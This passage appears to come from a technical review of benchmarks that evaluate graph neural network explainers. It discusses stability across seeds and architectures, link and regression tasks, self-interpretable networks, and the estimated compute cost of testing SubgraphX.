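| Scores on different architectures | Longa and colleagues | Longa and colleagues | Longa and colleagues |
| Node classification | GraphXAI, GraphFramEx | GraphXAI, GraphFramEx | GraphXAI, GraphFramEx |
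| Graph classification | GraphXAI, GNNX-Bench | GraphXAI, GNNX-Bench | GraphXAI, GNNX-Bench |
| Links and regression | July 2026 benchmark | – | – |

SubgraphX has the most dashes. *GraphFramEx* reports that the characterization score of every method, including SubgraphX, varied little over five seeds. But that score is an average over ten datasets with 100 nodes each, and it can stay steady while individual explanations change. In *GNNX-Bench*, GNNExplainer's sufficiency stayed steady even though its explanations changed.

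GEM is also missing from GNNX-Bench's seed and architecture tables. GEM estimates how much each edge contributes causally to the prediction and trains an autoencoder to reproduce those estimates. Running time is an obvious reason to omit SubgraphX but a less likely reason to omit GEM, which explains new graphs quickly once trained.

The ranking of explainers can change with the network architecture. In an appendix, GraphFramEx compares a GCN, a GAT and a GIN on Cora, with the true label as the target. Fidelity+ was fairly consistent across the three networks, but Fidelity− was not. GNNExplainer seemed to do well only with the GAT, Integrated Gradients did much better with the GIN, and Saliency did worse with the GCN. GraphFramEx's main ranking uses only GCNs, so GNNExplainer's weak position there may partly reflect the choice of network. The comparison covers only one dataset, which is too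 little to show how large this effect is.

The suites' results are also hard to combine because they cover different tasks. GNNX-Bench tests factual explainers only on graph classification, and the July 2026 benchmark covers only node and link tasks, so their results for GNNExplainer have no task in common. GNNX-Bench nevertheless recommends RCExplainer and GNNExplainer for node classification as well, and suggests TAGExplainer for tasks other than node and graph classification. The suggestion is reasonable because TAGExplainer's first stage does not depend on the task, but none of the paper's experiments tests it.

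### Links and regression

Nerini and colleagues went beyond node and graph classification to link prediction. Their program explains a prediction about a link by searching the neighbourhoods of both end nodes, because the prediction depends on both. The table gives Pertinence, a score that compares an explainer's ranking with random rankings.

| Task | GNNExplainer, features | GNNExplainer, edges | Input×Gradient, features | Input×Gradient, edges |
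|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node regression | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Link classification | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Link regression | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

GNNExplainer's feature score is lower on all three of these tasks than on node classification, where it was 0.90. The drop may come from the datasets rather than the task, since regression and classification use different ones. The regression results come from one fully synthetic dataset and a modified version of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Nerini and colleagues warn that some of the patterns they found for regression may not hold elsewhere.

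PGExplainer would need changes before it could be tested on link prediction and regression. For link prediction, its small network would have to receive the embeddings of both target nodes. For regression, its loss would have to measure the error in a predicted number, because cross-entropy applies only to classes.

### Large graphs and newer kinds of network

Explainers have been tested on at least one large graph, the eBay graph in *GraphFramEx*, which has 1.2 million edges. But the graph neural network has only two layers, so each explanation involves only the part of the graph within two hops of a transaction. The difficulty of node classification for an explainer therefore depends more on the number of edges in this neighbourhood than on the size of the whole graph.

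In graph classification, the explainer has to handle the entire graph. The largest graphs in GNNX-Bench are the proteins in DD, which average 716 edges, and several explainers ran out of memory on some datasets. The ogbg-molhiv dataset has 41,127 graphs, but each is a small molecule. Kosan and colleagues tested three factual explainers on it and found similar sufficiency for all three.

None of the four suites in the coverage table includes a temporal graph, whose edges appear and disappear over time, or a graph transformer, in which nodes can exchange information without an edge between them. The eight architectures of Longa and colleagues do not include a graph transformer either. Results for message-passing networks may not apply in these settings. In a graph transformer, an edge mask cannot show that two unconnected nodes influenced each other, and SubgraphX's rule of ignoring nodes more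 than L hops away would not be justified. Specialised papers may have tested explainers on temporal graphs or graph transformers.

### Networks that supply their own explanations

The suites in the coverage table compare several explainers on the same trained network. That design does not suit self-interpretable networks, because each one produces its own explanations and raw outputs from different networks are on different scales. In *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) propose ten metrics for these networks, called AIM. They reduce every set of importance scores to a subgraph and compare subgraphs and predicted classes, so the scale of the outputs does not matter.

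Four of the tested networks have some built-in interpretability. KerGNN and GKNN are graph kernel networks, which learn a set of small graphs during training and base each prediction on how similar parts of the input are to these graphs. ProtGNN compares vectors with learned prototypes, and a GAT has attention weights that indicate which neighbours matter. A GIN served as the ordinary network for comparison.

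Graph kernel networks do not directly show which nodes of an input mattered, so Proszewska and Siddharth built SHAPExplainer. It first uses Shapley values to measure how much each learned graph contributed to the prediction. It then divides each contribution among the input's neighbourhoods in proportion to their similarity to that learned graph. For example, if a learned graph contributes 0.6 and two neighbourhoods have similarities of 3 and 1, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. A node's importance is the total received by the neighbourhood centred on it.

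The table shows the Jaccard similarity between the explanations and the known answers, measured on nodes.

| Network | Explainer | BA-2Motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| GAT | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| ProtGNN | Shapley value sampling | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| GKNN | SHAPExplainer | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| KerGNN | SHAPExplainer | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

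GKNN does about as well as an ordinary GIN with a post-hoc explainer, and the other interpretable networks generally do worse. Proszewska and Siddharth conclude that interpretable components do not guarantee good explanations. They chose the explainer for each network and the cut-off for each experiment by how well the result matched the known answer, which a user with a real problem would not have, so all the scores are probably optimistic.

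In GNNX-Bench, Kosan and colleagues suggest that training the network and the explainer together might fix the instability they found in post-hoc methods. But ProtGNN and both graph kernel networks had low consistency in the AIM tests, especially on real data, so joint training is not enough by itself. These results do not rule out the proposal, because AIM does not include GSAT, one of the jointly trained methods that Kosan and colleagues had in mind.

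Proszewska and Siddharth also altered the learned graphs and prototypes and checked whether the explanations of individual inputs changed. The explanations often changed little, which suggests that the networks may rely less on these components than their design implies. Many of the learned components were redundant.

Few studies check consistency. Proszewska and Siddharth compare 19 earlier papers and credit two with checking it. Their list omits GNNX-Bench, which would be a third. It includes RC-Explainer, a 2023 method that is different from RCExplainer, the 2021 method that GNNX-Bench tests. The two are easy to confuse when compiling results from several papers.

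### What the missing SubgraphX test would cost

The benchmarks have not compared SubgraphX's explanations across seeds and architectures, but doing so is feasible. Kosan and colleagues needed about 26.5 hours for one run on 435 Mutagenicity graphs. At that rate, running three seeds on each of four architectures (12 runs) would take a little over 13 days on the same workstation.

That design would still mix the effect of the architecture with the effect of retraining. Separating them requires training several copies of each architecture. Three copies would raise the number of runs to 36 and the time to 954 hours, or about 40 days.

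Using 100 graphs instead of 435 would save most of this time, since the 36 runs would then take about 219 hours, or nine days. If the overlap between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.25 across graphs, the standard error of the average is 0.025 with 100 graphs and 0.012 with 435. Either is small enough to distinguish an overlap like GNNExplainer's 0.47 on this dataset from one like RCExplainer's 0.72.

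Mahlau and colleagues' rewrite of SubgraphX might be much faster still. At a rough estimate of 6 to 19 seconds per graph, the original 12 runs on 435 graphs would take 9 to 28 hours. But some of the speed may come from its settings, so the test should use the same settings throughout and repeat a small part with more samples to show how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from sampling.
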